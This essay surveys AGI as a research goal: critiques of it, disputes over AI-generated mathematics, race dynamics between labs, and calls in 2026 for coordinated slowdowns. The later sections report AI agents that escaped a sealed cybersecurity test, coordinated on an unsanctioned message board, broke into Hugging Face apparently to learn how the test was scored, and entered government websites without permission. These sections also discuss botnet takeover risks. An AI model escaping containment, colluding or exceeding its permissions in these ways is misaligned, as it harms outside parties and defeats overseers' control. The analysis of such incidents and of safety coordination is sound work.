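Altman and Pachocki were more specific in their June 2026 statement, naming three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people would still decide what is worth doing. They also supported an international organisation that could help slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary.

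This is a little awkward given the Charter's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work. The two don't strictly conflict, because "most" is less than "everything", and people may choose to keep some jobs that machines could do. But employers will often choose a machine that is better and cheaper, and Altman and Pachocki don't explain what would stop them.

They also want to automate AI research itself. They expect that by March 2028 AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its human researchers. They have also said they want a fully autonomous researcher by that date, which is a more ambitious goal. They believe alignment is so hard that people will need AI's help to solve it. Automation would also speed up the development of more powerful models, which is one reason they want the world to be able to slow down.

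TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* points out that OpenAI published the statement on the day it confidentially filed to go public, so it may have been partly public relations. It also notes that promising everyone an AGI assumes agreement on what AGI is. Under the Charter's definition, each person would get a system that could do most jobs, but under a looser one they might just get a better version of ChatGPT.

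In September 2026 Altman went further, saying in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace "from here on". OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Brockman similarly told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". On this view AGI is still the goal, but the state of safety research determines how fast the company can pursue it.

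## Why do critics call AGI a poor research goal?

OpenAI may now let safety research determine how fast it moves, but it is still aiming for AGI, which some researchers think is a mistake at any speed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made the most detailed case in a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The 16 researchers, who work at universities, nonprofits and companies such as Google and Hugging Face, describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals. They argue that aiming for AGI makes each of these existing traps worse, so showing that other fields fall into them too doesn't fully answer the criticism.

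### Agreement, evidence and values

People fall for the "illusion of consensus" when they use the same word and so assume they have the same goal. Journalists and marketing departments use "AGI" so freely that readers may assume the experts agree on what it is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who wrote that researchers hope to build AGI but "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like".

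Many other goals have this problem, and the paper compares AGI with fairness. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of people who repay at different rates. It can approve the same share of each group or apply the same risk limit to everyone, but usually not both, and people can defend either policy as fair. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to such disagreements, as long as people notice them.

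By September 2026 many people had noticed this. When Brockman and Huang announced that AGI was here, critics immediately asked what they meant by it. The illusion probably now affects casual readers more than researchers. People can also work together on a vaguely defined goal while every definition calls for the same next step, as Irving's comparison with a long drive suggests.

Vague goals also lead to weak experiments, a trap that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "supercharging bad science". In one of their examples, a 2022 paper, Fei and colleagues took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". The model may have had that ability, but "imagination" usually means much more, and the critics object to using the word without asking whether the model has anything like the human faculty.

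Critics also complain that researchers often explore first and then present what they found as if they had set out to test it. Suppose a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons in which there is no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher had chosen in advance which comparison would count, the chance of a false success would be only 5%. The goal of "progress towards AGI" doesn't specify in advance which results would count, so almost any good result can.

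Psychologists and medical researchers had this trouble in work unrelated to AGI. Some of the more careful testing in AI also comes from people who take AGI seriously. ARC Prize, for example, kept most of its games private and reported how much a model's score depended on the software around it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of ARC-AGI, because they think it becomes one more benchmark for companies to chase. Scores on the third version rose very fast, which suggests they may be right that companies are chasing it, but a model that learns unfamiliar games that well has also gained a real ability.

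Researchers fall into the trap of "presuming value-neutrality" when they treat a goal as purely technical although it depends on political, social or ethical choices. "Intelligence", like "health", is partly a word of praise, so anyone who defines it is also deciding which abilities are worth having. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, for example, scores an agent on the rewards it collects in many environments, but not on whether it asks if those rewards are worth collecting.

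Doctors face the same difficulty with "health", so AGI is hardly a special case. Legg and Hutter could also reply that they made their choices easy to criticise by writing them down as mathematics, which let Bennett object that the formula depends on a choice of computer. Morris and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to tie each level of AGI to specific risks so that people can see which dangers the standard addresses. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that this might work.

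### Money, generality and exclusion

Researchers sometimes adopt a goal because of money, fashion or luck. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the "goal lottery", and compare it with the computer scientist Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery". For example, most researchers neglected neural networks for decades, while the industry put its money into expert systems, programs that follow rules taken from human specialists. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once had become widely available.

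OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which critics cite as an example of a badly chosen goal. A cure for a disease of the very poor may count for little on that measure, because the patients can't pay much. Medical research has long had the same bias, so the problem is common to any field that needs a lot of money.

AGI's defenders can partly answer this criticism by pointing to its history. In the 1990s, anyone who wanted to build thinking machines risked looking like a crank, so the early researchers can't have chosen the goal for money. The companies that took it up later had stronger financial reasons, but a goal isn't wrong just because someone makes money from it. The long neglect of neural networks is also a reason to let a stubborn minority keep pursuing an unpopular idea.

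Developers incur "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The term comes from "technical debt", which programmers use for a shortcut that someone will have to fix later with more work. A company that makes software for reading X-rays has to decide before selling it which patients it suits and how many tumours it can acceptably miss, whereas a company that sells a general chatbot can leave those decisions to the hospital, which may not make them either.

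Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and the variety of data it accepts, and point out that most papers never define the word. They also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's objection that engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but a system that is supposed to work in any environment has no such conditions.

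Of the six traps, this is the most specific to AGI, because generality is the point of AGI. Spreadsheets are flexible too, but nobody expects them to do everything. One defence is that the debt has often been worth taking on. OpenAI's general o3 model, for example, outscored one that the company had specially adapted to programming contests. But an employer still has to repay the debt by checking, task by task, whether a general model is good enough, because similar benchmark results can hide large differences, as Epoch AI found when it tested models on its own work.

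Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call their last trap "normalized exclusion", which means leaving people out of the choice of goals even though they have relevant knowledge or will live with the results. They give the example of image-recognition software from large companies that mistook Black people for gorillas, a problem that persisted more than eight years after it was first identified. They also doubt that the $100 billion profit threshold in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would lead to the most useful products, especially for minorities. Academic researchers have little say either, since even the top universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large companies.

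Governments and companies have excluded people from decisions about other large projects, such as motorways that cut through poor neighbourhoods. Excluding them is harder to excuse with AGI because its supporters expect it to change everyone's life and to replace experts in almost every field. But a lab could consult far more people without giving up AGI as its goal. Altman says he wants democratic processes to help settle the key decisions about AI, though he hasn't bound OpenAI to follow them.

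### Would a better definition be enough?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals instead of one, and let more communities and academic disciplines help choose them. This could mean dividing computing power among many projects instead of using most of it for AGI. They accept that a crisis such as climate change may require people to agree on a single aim, but they don't think research should start by assuming that one is needed.

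Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out a better definition of AGI, but they think it wouldn't go far enough. They don't want the field to have a single vision, which is often why people like AGI as a goal. They also think "intelligence" and "generality" have such attractive associations that even a careful definition would feed hype. And they think people who are trying to build AGI tend to forget the people who will use it. If the field must have one goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

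This suggestion is odd because the same researchers ask for specific goals, and "benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as "AGI". OpenAI already includes it in its mission. The researchers reply that there are well-established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. Those methods exist, but they can be used only after somebody has done the hard part of choosing which people and which needs.

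The critics' argument for pursuing many goals also works better for a whole field than for one company. A field can pursue many goals even if each lab has only one, and a lab that tried to pursue every worthwhile goal would probably do most of them badly. But a few companies pursuing AGI control so much computing power, and hire so many researchers, that their choice of goal limits everyone else's.

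### Who gains from the word?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that even "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term, which people use when they will profit from convincing others that their technology resembles a human. If so, "AGI" is also a marketing term, but one that promises more.

Mathematicians made a similar complaint about AI in general in the Leiden Declaration of 2026. It advised policymakers not to believe the hype, warning that technology companies have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do, The Next Web reported. Michael Harris, a Columbia University professor who helped write it, said the leading labs were in a "competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

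On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of internal Claude models (djbinder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Anyone who had taken the June warning about hype as a reason to doubt that AI could do serious mathematics was proved badly wrong within six months. Todd's review of forecasts also found that company leaders made smaller errors than superforecasters, most of whom presumably had nothing to sell.

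Commercial motives therefore don't show that a claim is false. Bender and Hanna's argument about who benefits from the word is stronger. Huang, for instance, sells the chips that labs use to pursue AGI. People should check what sellers tell them, and claims about AGI are unusually difficult to check.

### Would anything change when AGI arrived?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of ability will transform the world as soon as a lab reaches it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and immediately gave its owner a new power. AI has economic effects only through diffusion, the process in which companies build products, workers learn to use them, and businesses and laws adapt, which can take decades. Businesses and governments would therefore have nothing in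 particular to do in response to a company's announcement that it has built AGI.

Economic evidence from 2026 so far supports these critics, since models improved rapidly without large effects on GDP or employment. The September announcements of AGI also had few practical consequences. A formal declaration a year earlier could have had large consequences, but only because OpenAI and Microsoft had written AGI into a contract.

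Some effects don't require diffusion, however. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without any business having to adopt them first. A mathematical proof is also complete once someone has checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that neither example depended on crossing an AGI threshold. For anyone worried about break-ins, a model's hacking ability is more useful to track than whether it counts as AGI.

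### Is it too early to aim for AGI?

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph from May, argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature because bigger models improve only some of the necessary abilities. A system on the way to AGI should be able to do three things:

- handle a wide variety of tasks
- adapt to a new task without a person redesigning or retuning it
- change its own structure to suit the problem

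Kriuk calls scale "triumphant" at the first, considers its record on the second mixed, and thinks it has contributed almost nothing to the third. A language model, however large, remains a language model even when a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, would suit the problem better. Kriuk would aim first for systems that need no hyperparameters, the settings that people choose by hand, such as how fast a model learns or how many layers it has. A typical project involves at least fifty such choices. Kriuk doesn't claim that anyone has built a system without them.

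Astra is evidence against part of this argument. It learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games without being redesigned for each one. A language model also doesn't need to turn into a decision tree, because it can write a program that builds one, much as a person would. But Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, which people had chosen. Models also did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, so they are still poor at some of the work Kriuk wants them to take over.

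Even if Kriuk is right about the missing abilities, a lab might work on them and keep AGI as its long-term aim. The monograph itself describes adaptive systems as the way to get from narrow to general intelligence.

### A survey of researchers

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked to choose which should have priority, 77% of respondents picked designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% picked pursuing AGI directly.

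The options aren't really alternatives, since a person can want to build AGI and also want its risks to be acceptable, as nearly everyone would. This result therefore doesn't show that respondents oppose AGI. In the same survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research until the systems were fully safe and under control.

The survey was also conducted before any of the 2026 models were released. At the time, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some may since have become more interested in pursuing AGI and others more frightened of it, but it would take a new survey to find out which reaction is more common.

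### What happened in mathematics

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the subject by using its problems as a benchmark. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof three days earlier. Tao (2026), one of the 25, published the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

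The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that someone had a new idea. Other mathematicians would discuss the idea, simplify it and eventually put it in a textbook. If a machine can produce the solution without anyone understanding it, the solution is a less reliable sign of a new idea. The medallists also complained that companies rush to announce results without properly writing them up or crediting earlier work.

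They didn't mention AGI, and a lab that only wanted to sell mathematical software might have behaved the same way. But their complaint closely matches the goal lottery, because a famous proof brings a company a lot of attention whether or not it is what mathematicians need.

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of this but refused to sign. As a boy of about 11, Gowers recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote out differences between successive cubes, and then differences between those differences:

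| Row | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

He discovered that the same thing happens with any power. For fourth powers, the fourth differences are all 24, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. This got him no closer to proving Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better for having found it himself. This illustrates the medallists' point that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail to solve it.

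Gowers disagreed with them about the aim of mathematics. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, but others, including Gowers, seek understanding because it helps them solve problems, and he didn't want to tell them they had the wrong temperament. He still thinks mathematics is in crisis. The loss may even be worse for mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, because the machine does exactly what they want to do, and not just a proxy for it.

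Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on proofs too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He also compares hard problems to finding a ship's longitude, which once took enormous effort and now takes a satellite receiver. The comparison is less reassuring for people who want to understand how an answer works, because sailors only wanted to know where they were.

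OpenAI responded by asking an independent group to advise it on how to release mathematical results from its models. It announced the group on 21 September, along with the news that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems less than a month after the company began training it (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). Martin Hairer, a member of the group who had also signed the medallists' declaration, says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the nine members are unpaid and that no one from the labs joins their discussions.

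The group AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would involve and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), begin with a request that labs stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

A week later, OpenAI released a large collection of results from such a model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company followed some of the group's advice by setting rules for revisions and citations and by publishing computer-checkable versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on how many problems it had attempted. But it insisted on continuing to test its internal models on mathematics and other sciences, arguing that this speeds up the development of tools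 for scientists. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding AI's results, and ten days later Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported a further pledge.

The Association for Human Mathematics, founded that September, pointed out that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work and called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026).

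OpenAI has a good reason to test its models on unsolved problems, since the models can't have seen the answers in training. A lab that stopped testing its models on hard mathematics would also know less about how capable they were. But these reasons don't necessarily justify publishing hundreds of results at once. The harm to mathematics is still mostly a prediction, and the medallists' declaration includes no measurements showing that mathematicians now understand less or that fewer students are learning to do research.

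The dispute also shows a weakness in Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to be specific. The medallists object to goals like "Solve the Millennium Prize problems", even though that goal is very specific and a computer can check a formal proof. Involving mathematicians in choosing the goal would have helped more than wording it precisely.

Mathematicians can also change what they reward. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the other reply in Proofs and Prompts, finds it strange that universities would reward people for decades for the number of papers they publish, then blame machines for being good at producing them. *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", similar to the credit for new proofs. Labs that wanted to impress mathematicians would then have a reason to produce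 work that people could understand.

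## Does the pursuit of AGI drive unsafe racing?

The Fields medallists complained that AI companies rush to announce mathematical results. Rushing is more dangerous when a company is building a system it may not be able to control. Developers are racing when they cut safety effort, or move faster than they think wise, because they fear a rival will build such a system first. A company that moves fast because it believes its system is safe isn't racing, though it may be making a terrible mistake. Evidence of racing therefore must show what developers believed as well as what they did.

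### How a finish line could make labs careless

The argument that AGI causes racing has four steps:

1. Labs see AGI as a threshold, so one of them can be the first to cross it.
2. They think that whoever crosses first will gain a lasting lead.
3. Getting there first is therefore worth so much that speed matters more than care.
4. Labs cut safety work, because it uses time, staff and computing power that could help them arrive sooner.

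The goal of AGI implies a threshold that one lab could reach first, whereas a goal like "better software" does not. A lab can race towards that threshold as long as its leaders believe in it, even if it doesn't exist. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI is a threshold in any useful sense, and the argument over Astra suggests that a lab could reach AGI without anyone agreeing that it had.

Whether the first lab to build AGI would gain a lasting lead depends on the definition. If AGI is "as good as most people at most things", a rival could offer something similar a few months later, and customers could switch. A machine that beat the smartest humans at everything would also beat them at AI research, so it could help build its own successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If it let a lab do a year's research in a month, a lab that built it three months before its rival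 would do three years' research in that time. The rival would then speed up too, so the leader's advantage would last only if it used those three months to keep the rival from competing.

Leads have been short so far. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, for example, almost matched Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 within three months of Astra's release.

Companies can put speed ahead of safety without believing in AGI or expecting the winner to dominate the world. Boeing hurried the 737 MAX into service to compete with a new Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. Any business that fears losing customers has a reason to skimp on safety, especially if other people will bear much of the harm.

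AGI may still strengthen the temptation to hurry, by making second place seem worthless. Suppose coming first is worth 100, and a careful lab has a 40% chance of doing so. If the lab hurries, its chance rises to 60%, but it also runs a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves it with nothing.

| Strategy | Expected value if second place is worth 70 | Expected value if second place is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
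| Careful | 82 | 40 |
| Hurried | 79 | 54 |

A lab does slightly better by being careful in an ordinary market, where the runner-up can still earn good profits, but it does much better by hurrying if the winner takes everything.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this kind of argument into a mathematical model. They wrote of the first "proper" AI rather than AGI, and assumed that it would be extremely powerful. The model has five variables:

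- n is the number of labs.
- c is a lab's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is small, a weak lab can easily overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.
- s is the level of safety that a lab chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a lab minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

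Each lab's score is its capability, c, minus its safety level, s, and the lab with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one lab has a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.6, and another has a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.2. The first scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.3, so the less capable lab wins, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

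In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no lab can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

Take two labs, with µ and e both equal to 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start with a safety level of 0.9, so each has an even chance of winning. If one lab cuts its safety to 0.89, two things happen:

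- Its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. This costs it 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The gain is larger than the loss, so the lab cuts safety. The other lab reasons the same way, and they keep undercutting each other until safety reaches 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. They stop there because a further cut would bring a gain of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and an equal loss.

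Both labs would prefer that both stay completely safe. Each would then have a 50% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 25% in the equilibrium. Neither can get the better result alone, because if one lab is completely safe, the other gains by cutting corners.

When labs don't know anyone's capability, the general formula is:

safety = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each lab knows only its own capability, and when every lab knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to the two-lab example and three variations on it.

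| Situation | Labs know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five labs instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

*Chance of disaster*

Adding labs usually raises the risk. With five labs, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it loses less by making its own victory more dangerous, and cutting safety still improves its chances as much as before. An exception arises when each lab knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak labs then take risks, and a weak lab is unlikely to win against many others.

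Lower enmity between labs always reduces the risk, because a lab that would be fairly happy for its rival to succeed has little reason to take risks to beat it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

In the model, disaster is least likely when no lab knows how capable any lab is, including itself. A lab that knows it is weak can see that it will win only by taking risks. When all the labs know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by e, so the closest races are the most dangerous. If e is 1, a lab with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.3 against a rival on 0.6. Against a rival on 0.8, it chooses only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

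The AI industry of 2026 looks worrying in two respects. Labs know a good deal about each other because they publish benchmark scores for every new model, and the best models perform similarly. Secrecy isn't an easy solution, though, because it can stop labs from building the trust they need to reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

The percentages depend on the model's assumptions. Nobody has measured e or µ, and an e of 1 is extreme, since few people would think a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a lab down, but customers may prefer an agent they can trust, so safety work can help a company win. Finally, only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, whereas a real lab can do harm with an experimental system long before anyone wins.

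The model assumes that labs believe there is a prize for getting there first, since otherwise they would have no reason to compare scores. It doesn't require a definition of AGI, because each lab could have a different idea of what the prize is.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Talking about an AI race may help cause one, if believing in a race is enough to start it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in 2018 and warned that race rhetoric could discourage cooperation and careful work whether or not a race was under way. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the popular claim that China was racing the United States to AGI and found little evidence for it.

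A small change to the two-lab example shows the danger. A lab with no competitors can't gain anything by cutting safety, so it would choose a safety level of 1. If it wrongly believes it has an equally able and hostile rival, it will choose 0.5, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

False beliefs about rivals can also become true, because if American labs speed up for fear of China, the Chinese government has more reason to speed up as well. Gubrud had already warned of this kind of arms race in a 1997 paper on AGI. Suleyman now rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but others still use it to justify moving ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) cites the need to stop authoritarian states from building AI first as one reason not to pause. He also wants the United States to work with China on safety, and welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for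 reporting AI incidents.

However, criticism of race rhetoric doesn't show how much competition there is. China can want better AI for its army and industry without aiming for AGI. American labs also compete fiercely with each other, and would do so even without the rhetoric about China.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a sealed-off test of their cybersecurity skills, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to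 find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. But Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The break-in shows that OpenAI's containment was too weak, but not that OpenAI was racing. It would be evidence of racing if people at the company had doubted the containment and run the test anyway because they were afraid of falling behind. They may have thought the containment was good enough. Amodei says that similar but less serious incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This could be because competition makes every lab hasty, or because nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably.

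It is even harder to blame the pursuit of AGI. Any company that sells capable agents has to test whether they can hack into computers, partly to stop customers from misusing them, so a company that wasn't pursuing AGI could have run the same test with the same result.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost it

OpenAI announced the first of two pauses on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for caution, the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety.

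The pause was fairly limited. Axios described it as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause, so the pause can't have delayed the launch by much.

In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company had disclosed several cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent at finishing tasks but did not meet the company's standard on unauthorised behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier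 AI risk*, its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days while its rivals could carry on, which a lab that thought only about winning would not have done. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, it chose a higher level of safety and accepted a lower score. But it needed the second pause only about a month after announcing the first, so it probably hadn't fixed enough in August. It may have hurried back to work because of the competition, or misjudged the problem.

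OpenAI also had commercial reasons to slow down. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that breaks into websites. Computing power was also scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training costs a company less when it can use the same chips to serve paying customers.

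Neither pause shows much about the effect of having AGI as a goal. OpenAI had the same aim when it pressed ahead in July as when it stopped in September, but its evidence about the danger had changed.

### Why the labs asked for help to slow down

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, Axios reported. It warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Engineers were merging eight times as much new code a day as two years earlier, according to Quartz (2026). In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output.

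Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would only change which lab was in front, so it did not propose to stop by itself. Several well-resourced labs in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do best by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. The two labs in the worked example are in much the same position.

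The next month, employees of several labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 28 July (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and SmarterX later put the total above 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, Legg, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found another lab.

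The letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In its statement of support, which the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces, OpenAI said it expected the need to arise "at some point in the future". The letter is good evidence that many insiders don't trust competing companies to slow down at the right moment, but weaker evidence that they thought the moment had already come.

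By 12 September, Amodei thought it had. He wrote that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and because of the Hugging Face break-in. His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
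2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace "even at a cost".

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, asked why the companies needed anyone's help. He said they were at the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He accused them of wanting a waiver from competition law "so you can form a cartel". In his view, they already had enough reason to be careful, because they could expect to pay for any harm their products caused.

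Sacks's question is fair, since nobody was forcing these companies to train larger models. The prisoner's dilemma is part of the answer, because each lab might be willing to slow down only if the others did. The labs also can't agree to hold back products as freely as he implied, because they would risk breaking competition law. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. Liability doesn't work well for the worst dangers, since no company could pay for a catastrophe.

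A lab can still slow down a little by itself, and the amount indicates how strong the competitive pressure is. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if labs used the time for safety research. In November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which is at most about a ninth of that time. The comparison is a bit unfair, because his year or two would require the whole industry to slow down, and six weeks is a long time for one company to give up. But such a short delay is some of the best evidence of racing, because the company's chief executive says that his industry should be moving more slowly.

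Critics suspect that the companies have another motive for supporting a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He blames competition for market share and investors' money, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and was about to sell shares to the public. The leading company gains the most if everyone slows down together. That doesn't explain why OpenAI, which Karpf thought was losing to Anthropic at the time, agreed within hours.

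Amodei published the second part of his proposal on 30 November, this time as an outline for legislation. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes two further provisions. The government could block a training run or a release, and a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait would limit AI to about four to six generations a year, even if training took no time. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this rule, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. Also on 30 November, the leaders of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI may become.

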